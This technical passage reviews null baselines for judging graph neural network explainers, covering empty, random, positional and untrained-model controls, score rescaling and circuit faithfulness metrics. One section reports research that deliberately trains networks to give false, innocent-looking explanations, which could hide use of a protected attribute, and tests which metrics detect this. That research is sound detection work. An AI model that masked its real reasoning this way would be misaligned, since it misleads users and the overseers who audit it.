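There is little sign of this failure in the citation networks. No explainer's average fell below the null score on either metric in any of the twelve settings. Some averages might have done so if partial masking regularly pushed the models into unrelated classes. Zorro's smallest explanations also preserved most predictions, even though nearly everything else was zero. Averages can still hide individual nodes where partial masking did harm.

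The opposite mismatch may be more common. If the fully emptied input is the strangest one, as Picard and colleagues' Insertion results suggest for images, restoring almost any part makes the input more normal. An explainer could then beat the null score partly by restoring a lot of the input, whether or not it chose the right parts.

### Removing less of the input

One remedy is to remove only a small part of the input. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* gives the example of molecules that are mutagenic because of a nitro group. The explanation has two edges, far fewer than any whole molecule in the training data, so the model's output on it is unreliable. The paper's robust Fidelity− keeps the explanation and removes each other edge with a probability of 0.1. Its robust Fidelity+ removes each edge of the explanation with the same probability.

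To test these measures, the paper damages known explanations by deleting some of their edges and adding wrong ones, then checks whether the scores get worse as the damage increases. For Fidelity−, where lower is better, a perfect measure has a rank correlation of 1 with the amount of damage.

| Dataset | GCN, original | GCN, robust | GIN, original | GIN, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | −0.21 | 0.99 | −0.23 | 1.00 |
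| Tree-Grid | 0.46 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| MUTAG | −0.28 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The robust version ranks the explanations nearly perfectly in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, GIN on Tree-Grid, it ranks them almost exactly backwards, as the original does. The paper suggests that GIN, which was designed to classify whole graphs, may generalise poorly on this node-level task.

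The robust measures change the empty explanation so that, with these settings, it keeps about 90% of the edges. It should therefore score very well on robust Fidelity−. If a model needs all six edges of a five-node house, they all survive with probability 0.9⁶, or 0.53, while an explanation that selects the house always preserves them. The empty explanation's score is much higher than in the original test, which leaves less room for other explanations to improve on it, but the graphs being scored are far less unusual. On robust Fidelity+, the empty explanation still scores 0.

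Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) argue in *F-Fidelity* that a model may be unreliable even after a small removal, and that removing a fixed share of a very large explanation still produces a strange input. They report that ordinary fidelity sometimes rates completely random explainers above ones that match the known answer. Their method fine-tunes the model on inputs with elements removed at random, then limits each removal in the evaluation to the largest amount used in fine-tuning. They found that it recovered the known ranking of deliberately damaged explainers better than earlier measures did on images, time series and text.

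The limit also makes the comparison with the empty explanation fairer. Suppose an input has 100 elements and the limit is 10 replacements. If an explainer selects 20 elements, the test that keeps the explanation replaces 10 of the other 80. If the explanation is empty, the test replaces 10 of all 100, so both inputs contain the same amount of filler. If the model needs three particular elements, the empty explanation keeps all three with a probability of 0.73, while an explainer that selected them always keeps them.

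Because the evaluator scores explanations on a fine-tuned copy of the model, an accurate explanation of the original could score badly if fine-tuning changes which inputs the model relies on. The null score also has to come from the copy, since fine-tuning may have changed the default class.

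## Whether beating the empty explanation is enough

An explainer that beats the empty explanation has restored something the model can use. This is a low bar, because a large enough part of the input will often do the same, however it is chosen. An explainer could also pass by selecting whatever is close to the node in question, or by describing the input without regard to the model. Stronger null baselines take these shortcuts deliberately, so an evaluator can check whether a shortcut alone would have scored as well.

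### Random masks of the same size

In the two-input model from the soft-mask example, where class A scores 3x₁ + x₂ and class B scores 0.5, the empty explanation fails on the input (1, 1). An explainer that keeps one of the two inputs at random would have a validity of 1 against a null score of 0, because either input alone is enough for class A. If class B scored 1.5, the random mask would pass only half the time, and a validity of 1 would be evidence of a good choice.

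Redundant evidence makes random masks stronger. Suppose a paper contains 20 words, five of them typical of its subject, and any one of those five is enough for the model. Three words picked at random include at least one of the five 60% of the time, and six words do so 87% of the time. An explainer that picked six words and had a validity of 0.87 would look excellent next to the empty explanation, although it had done no better than chance.

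Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, included random masks in a benchmark of eight explainers. They kept the top 25% of each mask and measured how far the model's class probabilities on the kept part diverged from those on the whole input. Grad gave the most faithful feature explanations but beat random features by only 0.001, so the ranking alone would make it look more successful than it was.

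The benchmark's design may account for part of this narrow margin. Its basic synthetic graphs have 11 features, four of which carry information about the class. A quarter of 11 is two or three, and three features chosen at random include at least one of the informative four 79% of the time. An explainer can therefore nearly tie with a random mask either because it chose badly or because the test left little room to do better than random. Agarwal and colleagues raise a similar concern about older benchmarks, where a random node or edge can recover the planted answer.

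Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, build the random baseline into the score. For each node, they rank the edges within two links of it by gradient and take the top 10%. They compute the harmonic mean of Fidelity+ (for removing those edges) and 1 − Fidelity− (for keeping only them), then subtract the score of random edges at the same sparsity and multiply by 100. The empty explanation would be easy to beat on this metric because its Fidelity+ is 0, which makes its harmonic mean 0.

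Guo and colleagues applied this one explainer to eight models on eight datasets. The average gain over random edges was 31.3 for GFT and 24.3 for GIT, two models pretrained on many graphs, and 27.2 for GraphSAGE, a standard graph network. The other five models averaged 14.0 or less. Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient saliency consistently beats random edges for only a few models, but their results seem to show large gains for three models and smaller gains for the rest. UniGraph2 averages a gain of 9.6, and the GAT gains 3.4 on CiteSeer and 25.8 on WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles.

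A low lift can also come from the model rather than the explainer. If a model classifies a paper mostly from that paper's own text, removing any of the edges changes little, so no edge explainer could score well. Every row uses the same explainer, so the differences between rows come from the models and from how well gradients suit them, and the benchmark can't separate the two.

Random attribution is still used as a baseline. *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) compares its feature explanations with GradInput and random attribution by removing or keeping a fixed budget of top-ranked features. It replaces removed node features with their training averages.

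### Position in the graph

A random mask controls for size but not for where the selected elements lie. Suppose a node has five neighbours, each of which has 19 other neighbours, so there are 100 edges within two links of it. Ten edges drawn at random from these 100 miss all five of the node's direct edges 58% of the time. A rule that takes the closest edges first always includes all five, and removing them cuts the node off from the rest of the graph. This rule uses no information about the model, but it would probably beat random edges by a wide margin.

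So part of the lift that Guo and colleagues measured could come from gradients being larger near the node. Agarwal and colleagues' benchmark uses a different null. It draws random edges only from those attached to the node, so the null already includes some information about position.

Personalised PageRank gives a finer measure of position. A walker starts at the explained node and at each step either follows a random link or, with a fixed probability, jumps back to the start. A node's score is the share of time the walker spends there, so close and well-connected nodes score highest. The mask consists of the k highest-scoring nodes, where k is the size of the explanation being tested.

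Gradient methods can come close to such a ranking without any help from training. Take a three-layer GCN with the non-linear steps left out. If P is the matrix of link weights 1/√(d_i·d_j), then node i's score for class c is

Σ_j (P³)_ij · (x_j·w_c),

where x_j holds node j's features and w_c combines the learned weights of all three layers. The derivative with respect to feature f of node j is (P³)_ij·w_cf. If an explainer ranks nodes by the size of these derivatives, the learned weights multiply every node's total by the same number. The ranking depends only on P, and would be the same for a trained network and a random one.

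This matters for the house-shaped patterns in Funke and colleagues' synthetic test. If one floor corner of a house is connected to an outside node that has ten links, the weights (P³)_ij for the roof node are as follows.

| Node | Weight |
|---|---|
| Roof (the explained node) | 0.23 |
| Middle, left | 0.22 |
| Middle, right | 0.22 |
| Floor, free corner | 0.12 |
| Floor, attached corner | 0.10 |
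| Outside node | 0.01 |

The top five nodes are exactly those of the house, for any learned weights. The non-linear steps in a real network disturb this ranking, as do the node features in Funke and colleagues' versions of Grad and GradInput, but position alone evidently still determines much of the ranking.

However, an explanation that does no better than a structural null isn't necessarily wrong. APPNP spreads its class predictions along the edges using an approximation of personalised PageRank, so the PageRank scores are close to the weights the model gives each node's prediction. For that architecture, position is part of the correct explanation. Failing to beat the null would show only that the test can't distinguish an explainer that examined the model from one that examined only the graph.

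### Edge detectors and frequent words

For images, the equivalent shortcut is an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. It needs no model or training data, but it outlines the object in a photograph and can look like a convincing explanation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made this comparison in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, after finding that some explainers' maps depended on neither the model nor the relation between images and labels.

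An explainer for a citation network can describe the input instead of the model. The simplest mask that does this selects the words that occur in the input. Gradient methods ignore absent words, so they have an advantage over a random mask drawn from all 1,433 features in Cora. On this dataset, Zorro at its stricter threshold selects about 15 features for the GCN. Fifteen features drawn at random would include at most about four words that occur anywhere in a median computational graph. A fairer random baseline would draw all 15 from the words that occur.

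Word frequency could also explain some of the gradient methods' success in the retraining test. If a mask gives weight only to words that occur, adding up the masks of all training nodes favours common words, which are more useful to a retrained model than words that appear in only a few papers. GNNExplainer's masks are nearly uniform, so adding them up does not favour common words. The gradient methods might therefore beat GNNExplainer without identifying which words the model uses. Ranking the words by frequency and retraining on the top 10 or 100 would test this.

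### Untrained models

An explainer should produce a different explanation for a trained model than for one that has learned nothing. To check this, an evaluator keeps the explainer and the input, replaces the trained weights with random ones, and compares the two explanations. Whatever stays the same comes from the architecture, the graph or the input.

Funke and colleagues ran a version of this test on the synthetic graphs to find out whether better models lead to better explanations. They saved the GCN at six points during training. The table shows how each explainer's precision changed, and the last row is the rank correlation between that precision and the model's test accuracy over the six checkpoints.

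| Epoch | GNNExplainer | PGM-Explainer | PGExplainer | Grad | GradInput | Zorro, τ = 0.85 | Zorro, τ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 400 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 600 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 1,400 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
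| 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Correlation | −0.73 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

At epoch 1, when the weights are still random, Grad has its highest precision, 0.94. PGM-Explainer and GNNExplainer also do better at epoch 1 than on the finished model. Five nodes chosen at random would have a precision of about 0.16, the average share of nodes that belong to houses. Grad easily beats both random choice and the empty explanation, which has a precision of 0.00.

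Grad's selections depend somewhat on the model, since their precision falls to 0.62 at epoch 400 before recovering. But given the results in the table, precision on these graphs can't be used as evidence that Grad has explained the trained model. Funke and colleagues reach a related conclusion, that better models don't necessarily lead to better explanations. They note that the network only has to tell the two communities apart in this setting.

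Zorro's precision of 0.00 at epoch 1 is probably the most sensible result in that row, although it looks like a failure. An untrained network may well give nearly every input the same class, in which case even an all-zero mask passes Zorro's threshold. Zorro would then add one node or one feature and stop. A node without features, or a feature without nodes, selects no entries, so the explanation would be effectively empty.

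That zero raises Zorro's correlations a lot. If the model was least accurate at epoch 1, leaving out that checkpoint lowers the correlation from 0.73 to about 0.6 for τ = 0.85, and from 0.47 to about 0.2 for τ = 0.98. Funke and colleagues say the model still can't distinguish house nodes from the rest at epoch 200, yet Zorro already finds the house with a precision of 0.92. So Zorro too can score well on the planted pattern before the model has learned it.

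The full explanation, which selects every node, is also a useful baseline because it exposes an oddity in the published scores. Its precision and accuracy would both be about 0.16. In the main synthetic comparison, PGExplainer has a precision of 0.19 and an accuracy of 0.21. A five-node explanation would have an accuracy of at least 0.68 on these graphs even if all five nodes were wrong, so 0.21 doesn't fit an explanation of that size. It looks more like the score of a mask that kept almost every node, although the published entropy of 1.73 corresponds to five or six nodes.

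*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) applies the same control outside classification, to neural networks that plan delivery routes by choosing one customer after another. Afifi ranks the customers by gradient, perturbs the top-ranked one, and records how often the network's next choice changes.

| Encoder | Trained | Random weights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.47 | 0.27 | 1.7 |
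| Graph network | 0.49 | 0.12 | 4.2 |
| Graph network with expert layers | 0.47 | 0.14 | 3.5 |

The trained networks score almost the same on this measure, and only the control separates them. Afifi infers that part of the attention model's saliency comes from its architecture. But the untrained attention model may instead be choosing between nearly tied customers, since perturbing the top-ranked customer changes its choice 27% of the time but lowers the log-probability of that choice by only 0.01 on average. Any small disturbance could then change the choice. Perturbing a random customer in the same untrained model would show whether the changes depend on the saliency ranking.

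Validity would be a poor measure for this kind of control, because if an untrained network assigns every input to the same class, every mask has a validity of 1, including the empty one. A better test is to compare the two explanations directly, by checking how much the ranking changes when the weights change.

### Removing and retraining

The model may behave strangely on partly emptied inputs, which weakens the tests themselves and every null so far. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with a remove-and-retrain test, which measures how much accuracy a new model loses when it is trained on images whose top-ranked pixels have been replaced with filler. Because the filler is present throughout training, a drop in accuracy should reflect lost information. Many popular explainers did no better than a random ranking.

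*GInX-Eval* applied a similar test to graphs in 2023, fine-tuning the model after removing edges. It also found that many explainers, including gradient methods, identified important edges no better than chance. Guo and colleagues report gains over random edges, but the two tests measure different things. Suppose a model relies on one citation and a second citation carries the same information. Removing the first changes the original model's prediction, but a retrained model can use the second and predict just as well. An explainer that identified exactly what the original model used can therefore still tie with random edges after retraining, because the data contain redundant information.

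Retraining also lets an explanation score well by encoding the label. For example, an explainer might mark one background pixel in every picture of a cat and a different one in every picture of a dog. If the evaluator keeps only the marked pixels and retrains, the new model can classify perfectly from the position of the remaining pixel, although neither pixel had anything to do with cats or dogs. Funke and colleagues' version of the test avoids this because it keeps the same features for every node, so the selection can't vary with the class.

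### Explanations that carry the label without explaining it

The design of self-explaining graph networks contains the same loophole. In such a network, an extractor e selects a subgraph R = e(G) from the graph G, and a classifier g, trained together with e, predicts the label from R. The network gives the user R as the explanation. *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that R can be unrelated to how the network reached its answer.

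Their main example uses graphs of red and blue nodes, labelled 1 if blue nodes outnumber red ones and 0 otherwise. Every graph also contains one isolated green node and one isolated violet node, which say nothing about the label because they are always there. The network can still solve the task perfectly as follows:

1. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes.
2. If there are at least as many red nodes as blue, it selects the green node. Otherwise it selects the violet node.
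3. The classifier predicts 0 when it receives green and 1 when it receives violet.

The explanation for a graph with six blue nodes and four red ones is then the violet node. The extractor did the counting that decided the label, but the explanation leaves it out. Swapping the roles of green and violet gives another perfect network with the opposite explanations.

This explanation, the violet node, would beat both the empty explanation and a random mask of the same size, even though it contains no information about the count. The classifier returns the original class every time it is given the violet node. It returns 0.5, which is no decision, when it is given nothing. When it is given one of the graph's 12 nodes at random, it returns the right class once in 12 draws, the wrong class once in 12, and no decision otherwise.

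Azzolin and colleagues generalise the example. They define an anchor set as a collection of single nodes, one per class, that appear in every graph. They prove that five published designs (GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN) can reach the best possible loss by selecting the anchor node that stands for the right label, provided that an anchor set exists, the label depends only on the graph, and the extractor makes hard selections. They do not prove that training will find this solution. Their earlier work on trivial explanations had shown that small, uninformative subgraphs can minimise these losses; here the selected nodes are also irrelevant to the task.

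#### Planting false explanations

Azzolin and colleagues tested whether real networks can learn such a code by training them to do so. They chose an irrelevant explanation for each class and added a loss term that rewards the extractor for selecting it. They tested three designs (GSAT, DIR and SMGNN) on four datasets: the coloured graphs, handwritten digits converted to graphs, molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, and sentences labelled by sentiment. The planted explanations included background pixels for the digits and punctuation for the sentences.

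The networks learned the planted explanations with an F1 score of at least 92% in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception was SMGNN on the sentences, which scored 59% on a test set containing unusual graphs but 96.5% on ordinary validation data. Accuracy hardly fell. GSAT's went from 94.7% to 93.8% on the digits, and DIR's rose from 41.8% to 94.7%. Someone who controls the training could therefore hide a model's use of, say, a protected attribute behind an innocent-looking explanation.

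#### Which metrics notice

These planted explanations are known to be false, so they make a good test of the metrics. Azzolin and colleagues gave each metric up to 50 altered versions of every graph. A sufficiency metric rejects an explanation if the network's prediction changes on any altered version, and a necessity metric rejects it if the prediction stays the same on any of them. The table gives the percentage of false explanations that each metric rejected (higher is better), as a range over the three designs.

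| Alteration | Coloured graphs | Digits | Molecules | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everything else (Fidelity−) | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Remove the explanation (Fidelity+) | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Swap the rest with another graph's | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Remove some other edges (robust Fidelity−) | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Alter both parts by their relevance scores | 5–50 | 91–95 | 55–69 | 23–42 |
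| Add back any part of the rest (EST) | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

Two other metrics, which remove edges inside the explanation, rejected between 44% and 75% on the digits and molecules. They could not run on the other datasets because the planted explanations there have no edges.

The older metrics tend to fail on particular datasets rather than on all of them. The metric that swaps the rest of the graph detects 99% of the false explanations on molecules, slightly more than the new metric, but almost none on the coloured graphs. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) had already found in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that faithfulness metrics aren't interchangeable.

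The coloured graphs show how a false explanation can pass. Removing edges can't change a count of nodes, so robust Fidelity− detects no change. Removing everything except the green node leaves zero red and zero blue nodes. Since zero is at least as many as zero, the extractor selects green again and the prediction stays at 0. Class 0 is this network's default class, so the false explanation passes for the same reason an empty one does.

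#### The proposed remedy

Azzolin and colleagues' Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) adds parts of the original graph back to the explanation in every possible combination. If any of these larger graphs changes the prediction, the explanation is not sufficient. For the graph with six blue and four red nodes, adding the green node and the four red ones to the violet node changes the label to 0, so EST rejects the explanation. The first condition for a prime implicant explanation is also that the prediction stays the same in all of these larger graphs.

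There are too many combinations to try, so the evaluator samples them, and the number of samples matters. Suppose a graph has 20 blue and 5 red nodes and each sample keeps every coloured node with probability one half. Red matches or outnumbers blue in only 0.2% of samples, so an evaluator who draws 50 samples would find the problem about 10% of the time. Azzolin and colleagues report that drawing more samples raises EST's rejection rate from about 50% to about 65%, while the other metrics either don't improve or level off at around 17%.

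The benchmark needs a null baseline of its own, because a metric that rejected every explanation would score 100%. EST rejects all of GSAT's planted explanations on the digits, but only 2.4% of those from an ordinarily trained GSAT, whose explanations mostly select the digit itself. EST can still reject a good explanation if one of the larger graphs is unusual enough to disrupt the model's prediction. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider a false alarm less harmful than deceiving a user.

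EST treats empty and full explanations very differently from how validity treats them. It rejects an empty explanation if the sample includes any part of the graph that the model puts in another class, so a default class adds little to the score. A full explanation always passes because there is nothing left to add back. On the sentences, the ordinary GSAT returned the entire graph as its explanation, and EST rejected none of these explanations. Evaluators who use EST therefore still need to measure explanation size.

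#### Without an attacker

Networks that nobody had manipulated also produced misleading explanations. SMGNN classified 87% of the digits correctly while selecting background pixels, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. DIR reached 98% accuracy on the coloured graphs by selecting green and violet nodes. On the sentences, SMGNN selected emotional words, and EST rejected only 4.3% of its explanations.

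Azzolin and colleagues trained these networks with ordinary losses, but sometimes with unusual settings. They tuned the networks to give small explanations, and cut the share of nodes that DIR keeps on the coloured graphs from 50% to 1%. Their results show that tuning for small explanations can produce this failure, but are weaker evidence of how common it is under default settings.

Explainers such as Grad and Zorro are less exposed to this loophole because they are applied to a finished model. The model never trained on their masks, so it could not have learned a code shared with the explainer. Such a code becomes possible again if the evaluator retrains the model on a separate mask for each input.

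### What each comparison supports

| Null baseline | If the explainer beats it | If the explainer ties with it |
|---|---|---|
| Empty explanation | The mask restored something the model could use | The mask restored nothing useful on balance, because of a poor choice or tiny weights |
| Random mask of equal size | The choice of elements helped, beyond their number | Size could account for the score, or the evidence is so redundant that any choice works |
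| Nearest nodes or PageRank | The selection reflects more than closeness | Position could account for the score, or the model itself weights nodes by position |
| Edge detector or frequent words | The selection is more than a description of the input | The explainer may have ignored the model, or the model relies on the same obvious parts |
| Same explainer on an untrained model | The result depends on what the model learned | Architecture and input could account for the result |
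| Full explanation | The explainer can leave out parts of the input at no cost | Its selection may be no more selective than keeping everything |

The last row means something different for validity, because the full explanation always scores 1 and no explainer can beat that. An explainer succeeds on this metric by matching that score with a much smaller selection, as Zorro does on most of the citation networks.

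An explainer that beats one null may not beat the others. Grad's precision of 0.87 on the trained synthetic model is far above the 0.16 that random nodes would get, so neither size nor luck explains it. But Grad also has a precision of 0.94 on the untrained network, so position might explain it. On the citation networks, the converted gradient masks clearly beat the empty explanation, but a random mask of the same size, or the nearest papers, might have done as well.

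## How to report null baselines in a comparison

To judge an explainer's score, readers need the null scores for the same model, dataset and metric, but the main graph benchmarks omit at least some of them. Adding them takes a few extra rows in a results table. Readers can also use the empty and full baselines to rescale the other scores, which makes them easier to compare across models and datasets.

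### Rescaled scores

The new scale puts the empty explanation at 0 and the full explanation at 1. For a score s, the rescaled score is

(s − s_empty)/(s_full − s_empty).

For validity, s_full is 1. With GIN, GNNExplainer has a validity of 0.83 on Cora and 0.71 on PubMed, which looks like a modest difference. But the empty explanation scores 0.11 on Cora and 0.50 on PubMed, so the rescaled scores are much further apart:

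- Cora: (0.83 − 0.11)/(1 − 0.11) = 0.81
- PubMed: (0.71 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.42

The table shows the same rescaling for the other explainers with GIN. Each cell gives the validity that Funke and colleagues published, then the rescaled value, which I calculated from their figures.

| Explanation | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.11 / 0 | 0.08 / 0 | 0.50 / 0 |
| Grad | 0.15 / 0.04 | 0.12 / 0.04 | 0.50 / 0 |
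| PGExplainer | 0.34 / 0.26 | 0.54 / 0.50 | 0.57 / 0.14 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.76 / 0.74 | 0.62 / 0.24 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.58 / 0.54 | 0.71 / 0.42 |
| Zorro, τ = 0.98 | 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.91 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.74 |
| Full | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

Rescaling never changes the order of the explainers within a column, because every score in the column goes through the same formula, but it can change comparisons between columns. For example, GNNExplainer's raw validity is higher on PubMed than on CiteSeer, but its rescaled validity is lower.

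Rescaling scores so that the null baseline is 0 and the maximum is 1 can also remove an apparent difference between datasets. GNNExplainer's RDT-Fidelity with GIN is 0.52 on Cora and 0.67 on PubMed. The null scores are 0.18 and 0.42, so the rescaled values are 0.41 and 0.43.

Rescaled validity is the lowest validity that an explainer can have on the nodes where the empty explanation fails to preserve the prediction. If the explainer preserves the prediction on every node where the empty explanation does, its rescaled validity is the share of the remaining nodes on which it also preserves the prediction. If it fails on some of the easy nodes, it must succeed on more of the others to get the same score. For GNNExplainer with GIN, the published averages imply a validity between 0.81 and 0.93 on the nodes where the empty explanation fails on Cora. On PubMed, the range is wider, from 0.42 to 1.00.

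Negative scores are harder to compare across settings. An explainer that never preserved a prediction would score −0.12 on Cora and −1.00 on PubMed, although it failed equally on both.

### Earlier uses of the same scale

The idea has a precedent in research on text. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) found that human rationales, the passages people mark as the reason for a label, don't always score well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and asked whether the rationales or the metrics were at fault. They defined the null difference as the gap between the model's output on the full text and its output on no text, then used it for min-max normalisation, which subtracts the bottom of a range and divides by its width. For sufficiency, the empty rationale is the bottom of the range and the full text is the top, so the scale is the same as the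 one above.

Carton and colleagues' datasets include WikiAttack, a set of comments labelled by whether they contain a personal attack. Annotators had little to mark in harmless comments, so many of those rationales were short or empty, yet their sufficiency was high. It was much lower after normalisation, and Carton and colleagues conclude that these rationales were barely more informative than an empty one. Presumably the model tended to predict "no attack" when it received no text.

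Researchers who study the inside of language models use the same formula for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's internal components that is supposed to carry out a particular task, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

(m(C) − m(∅))/(m(M) − m(∅)),

where m measures performance on the task, M is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit. If m is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 for the empty circuit and 3.3 for C, the faithfulness of C is 2.8/3.5, or 0.80.

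Marks and colleagues apply the same formula to everything outside the circuit and call the result completeness. If the rest of the model has an m of 1.2, completeness is 0.7/3.5, or 0.20. *RelP* (2025) notes that an ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better. Faithfulness corresponds to keeping an explanation, and completeness to removing it.

A single faithfulness score depends on how large a circuit the evaluator chooses. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of research, therefore measures faithfulness f at several sizes k, where k is the share of the model's connections that the circuit contains. It defines two scores:

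- CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk, where higher is better
- CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, where 0 is best

Both integrals run from k = 0 to k = 1, and the benchmark approximates them from a few circuit sizes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests CPR for finding circuits that perform a task well and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including unwanted behaviour.

The two scores can disagree because faithfulness, f, can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. Suppose f is 0 for the smallest 20% of circuit sizes and 1 for all the others. CPR is then 0.8 and CMD is 0.2. If f instead rises to 1.5 for sizes between 20% and 60%, CPR improves to 1.0 and CMD worsens to 0.4.

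*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to a related feature of CMD. A method that ranks components by absolute size may correctly find ones with a strong negative effect and include them. Including them lowers f and raises CMD, so the method gets a worse score for a correct finding.

Evaluators could also score explanations across a range of sizes instead of choosing a threshold. The resulting curve would start at the empty explanation and end at the full one, so neither could be left out by accident.

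### When the scale breaks down

The rescaled score becomes unstable when the empty and full explanations have nearly the same score. Suppose the empty explanation is valid for 294 of 300 nodes, so the null score is 0.98. An explainer that is valid for 297 nodes gets a rescaled score of 0.5, and one that is valid for 291, only six fewer, gets −0.5. If the null score is 1, the formula divides by zero.

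A trained model can give the same answer for every input, and then even the empty explanation has a validity and an RDT-Fidelity of 1. This happened with some of the models when Janczak (2024) trained a GIN and a GCN ten times each on cancer data for the bachelor's thesis *Influence of graph neural network architecture on explainability of protein-protein interaction networks*.

A raw average can hide runs where the model always predicts the same class, so that even an empty explanation scores 1. Janczak reports a mean RDT-Fidelity of 0.88 over ten GIN runs. If two of those models were constant, for example, the other eight would have averaged only 0.85. Reporting the null baseline's score for each trained model would have shown which runs couldn't test the explainer.

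The thesis also shows the risk of assuming a null score instead of measuring it. One of its metrics measures the effect of replacing the important nodes with average values. Janczak takes 0.5 as the ideal result, because a model without its evidence would supposedly choose randomly between two classes, and penalizes explanations for deviating from 0.5 in either direction. But a model with a default class would predict that class every time. If that class made up 30% of the original predictions, replacing every node would change the other 70%, and the full explanation would be penalized.

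Rescaling single cases before averaging causes a similar problem. The table shows a model's probability for its original class on two inputs.

| Input | Full | Empty | Explanation | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Second | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 | −2.00 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.605 | 0.66 |

The average of the two rescaled scores is −0.63, although the explanation lost only 0.06 on the second input. Rescaling the averages gives 0.66. Averaging before rescaling is safer, as is reporting the raw scores and the denominator so that readers can see when the denominator is small.

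The formula also fails when the full explanation doesn't have the best possible score. On the synthetic graphs, the empty explanation has an accuracy of 0.84 against the planted houses, while the full explanation would have about 0.16. The denominator is then negative, so GNNExplainer's accuracy of 0.81, which is below the null score, becomes +0.04, and Grad's much better 0.95 becomes −0.16. For metrics like this, the top of the scale should be the best attainable score, which here is 1. GNNExplainer then gets −0.19 and Grad gets 0.69.

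### Null rows in graph benchmarks

Every table of explainer scores in GraphXAI, a benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues, has a row for random explanations but none for empty ones. The random row shows that five of the eight explainers score worse than random node masks on MUTAG, a dataset of molecules. The random masks have an unfaithfulness of 0.590, where lower is better, and the five explainers range from 0.598 to 0.672. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.03, so most of these five are hard to tell apart from random selection.

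On Benzene, MUTAG's companion dataset, SubgraphX agrees best with the known answer, but its unfaithfulness is 0.513, the same as the random score. On synthetic graphs, its edge explanations have an unfaithfulness of 0.548, clearly worse than the 0.419 for random edges. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless describe SubgraphX's edge explanations as the most reliable on average across their five metrics.

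A row for the empty explanation would help explain why Grad and random features nearly tie on feature explanations, with unfaithfulness scores of 0.015 and 0.016. The full explanation scores 0 by definition. If the empty explanation scored 0.02, the features would barely affect the model, and no feature explainer could do much better than random. If it scored 0.40, Grad and random features would both have removed about 96% of that unfaithfulness, which would suggest that the evidence is highly redundant. The published table is consistent with either case.

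*BAGEL* has no null baseline among its explainers. For node or edge explanations, Rathee and colleagues average sufficiency and comprehensiveness over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of each mask. Including 0% and 100% would add the empty and full rows. The 0% row would have to keep the nodes and remove only the edges, so that the model still has something to classify.

### The cost of a missing row

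Funke and colleagues also left out the empty explanation when they measured the validity and RDT-Fidelity of explainers on Amazon Computers, a dense network of products.

| Method | GCN | GAT | GIN | APPNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradInput | 0.31 / 0.12 | 0.15 / 0.10 | 0.17 / 0.26 | 0.30 / 0.18 |
| Grad | 0.32 / 0.12 | 0.15 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.31 / 0.19 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.77 / 0.43 | 0.75 / 0.58 | 0.26 / 0.26 | 0.95 / 0.30 |
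| PGM-Explainer | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.25 / 0.24 | 0.17 / 0.27 | 0.82 / 0.38 |
| PGExplainer | 0.16 / 0.15 | 0.18 / 0.19 | 0.10 / 0.54 | 0.37 / 0.15 |
| Zorro, τ = 0.98 | 0.93 / 0.98 | 0.47 / 0.98 | 0.48 / 0.99 | 0.82 / 0.99 |

There are two obvious guesses for the null validity with the GCN. With ten product classes, it could be about 0.10. But GradInput came within 0.01 of the null score in all twelve citation settings, and its weights should be even smaller on Amazon's larger graphs. That would put the null validity near GradInput's own 0.31. The choice changes the meaning of the GCN column:

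| Method | Raw validity | Rescaled, if null is 0.10 | Rescaled, if null is 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
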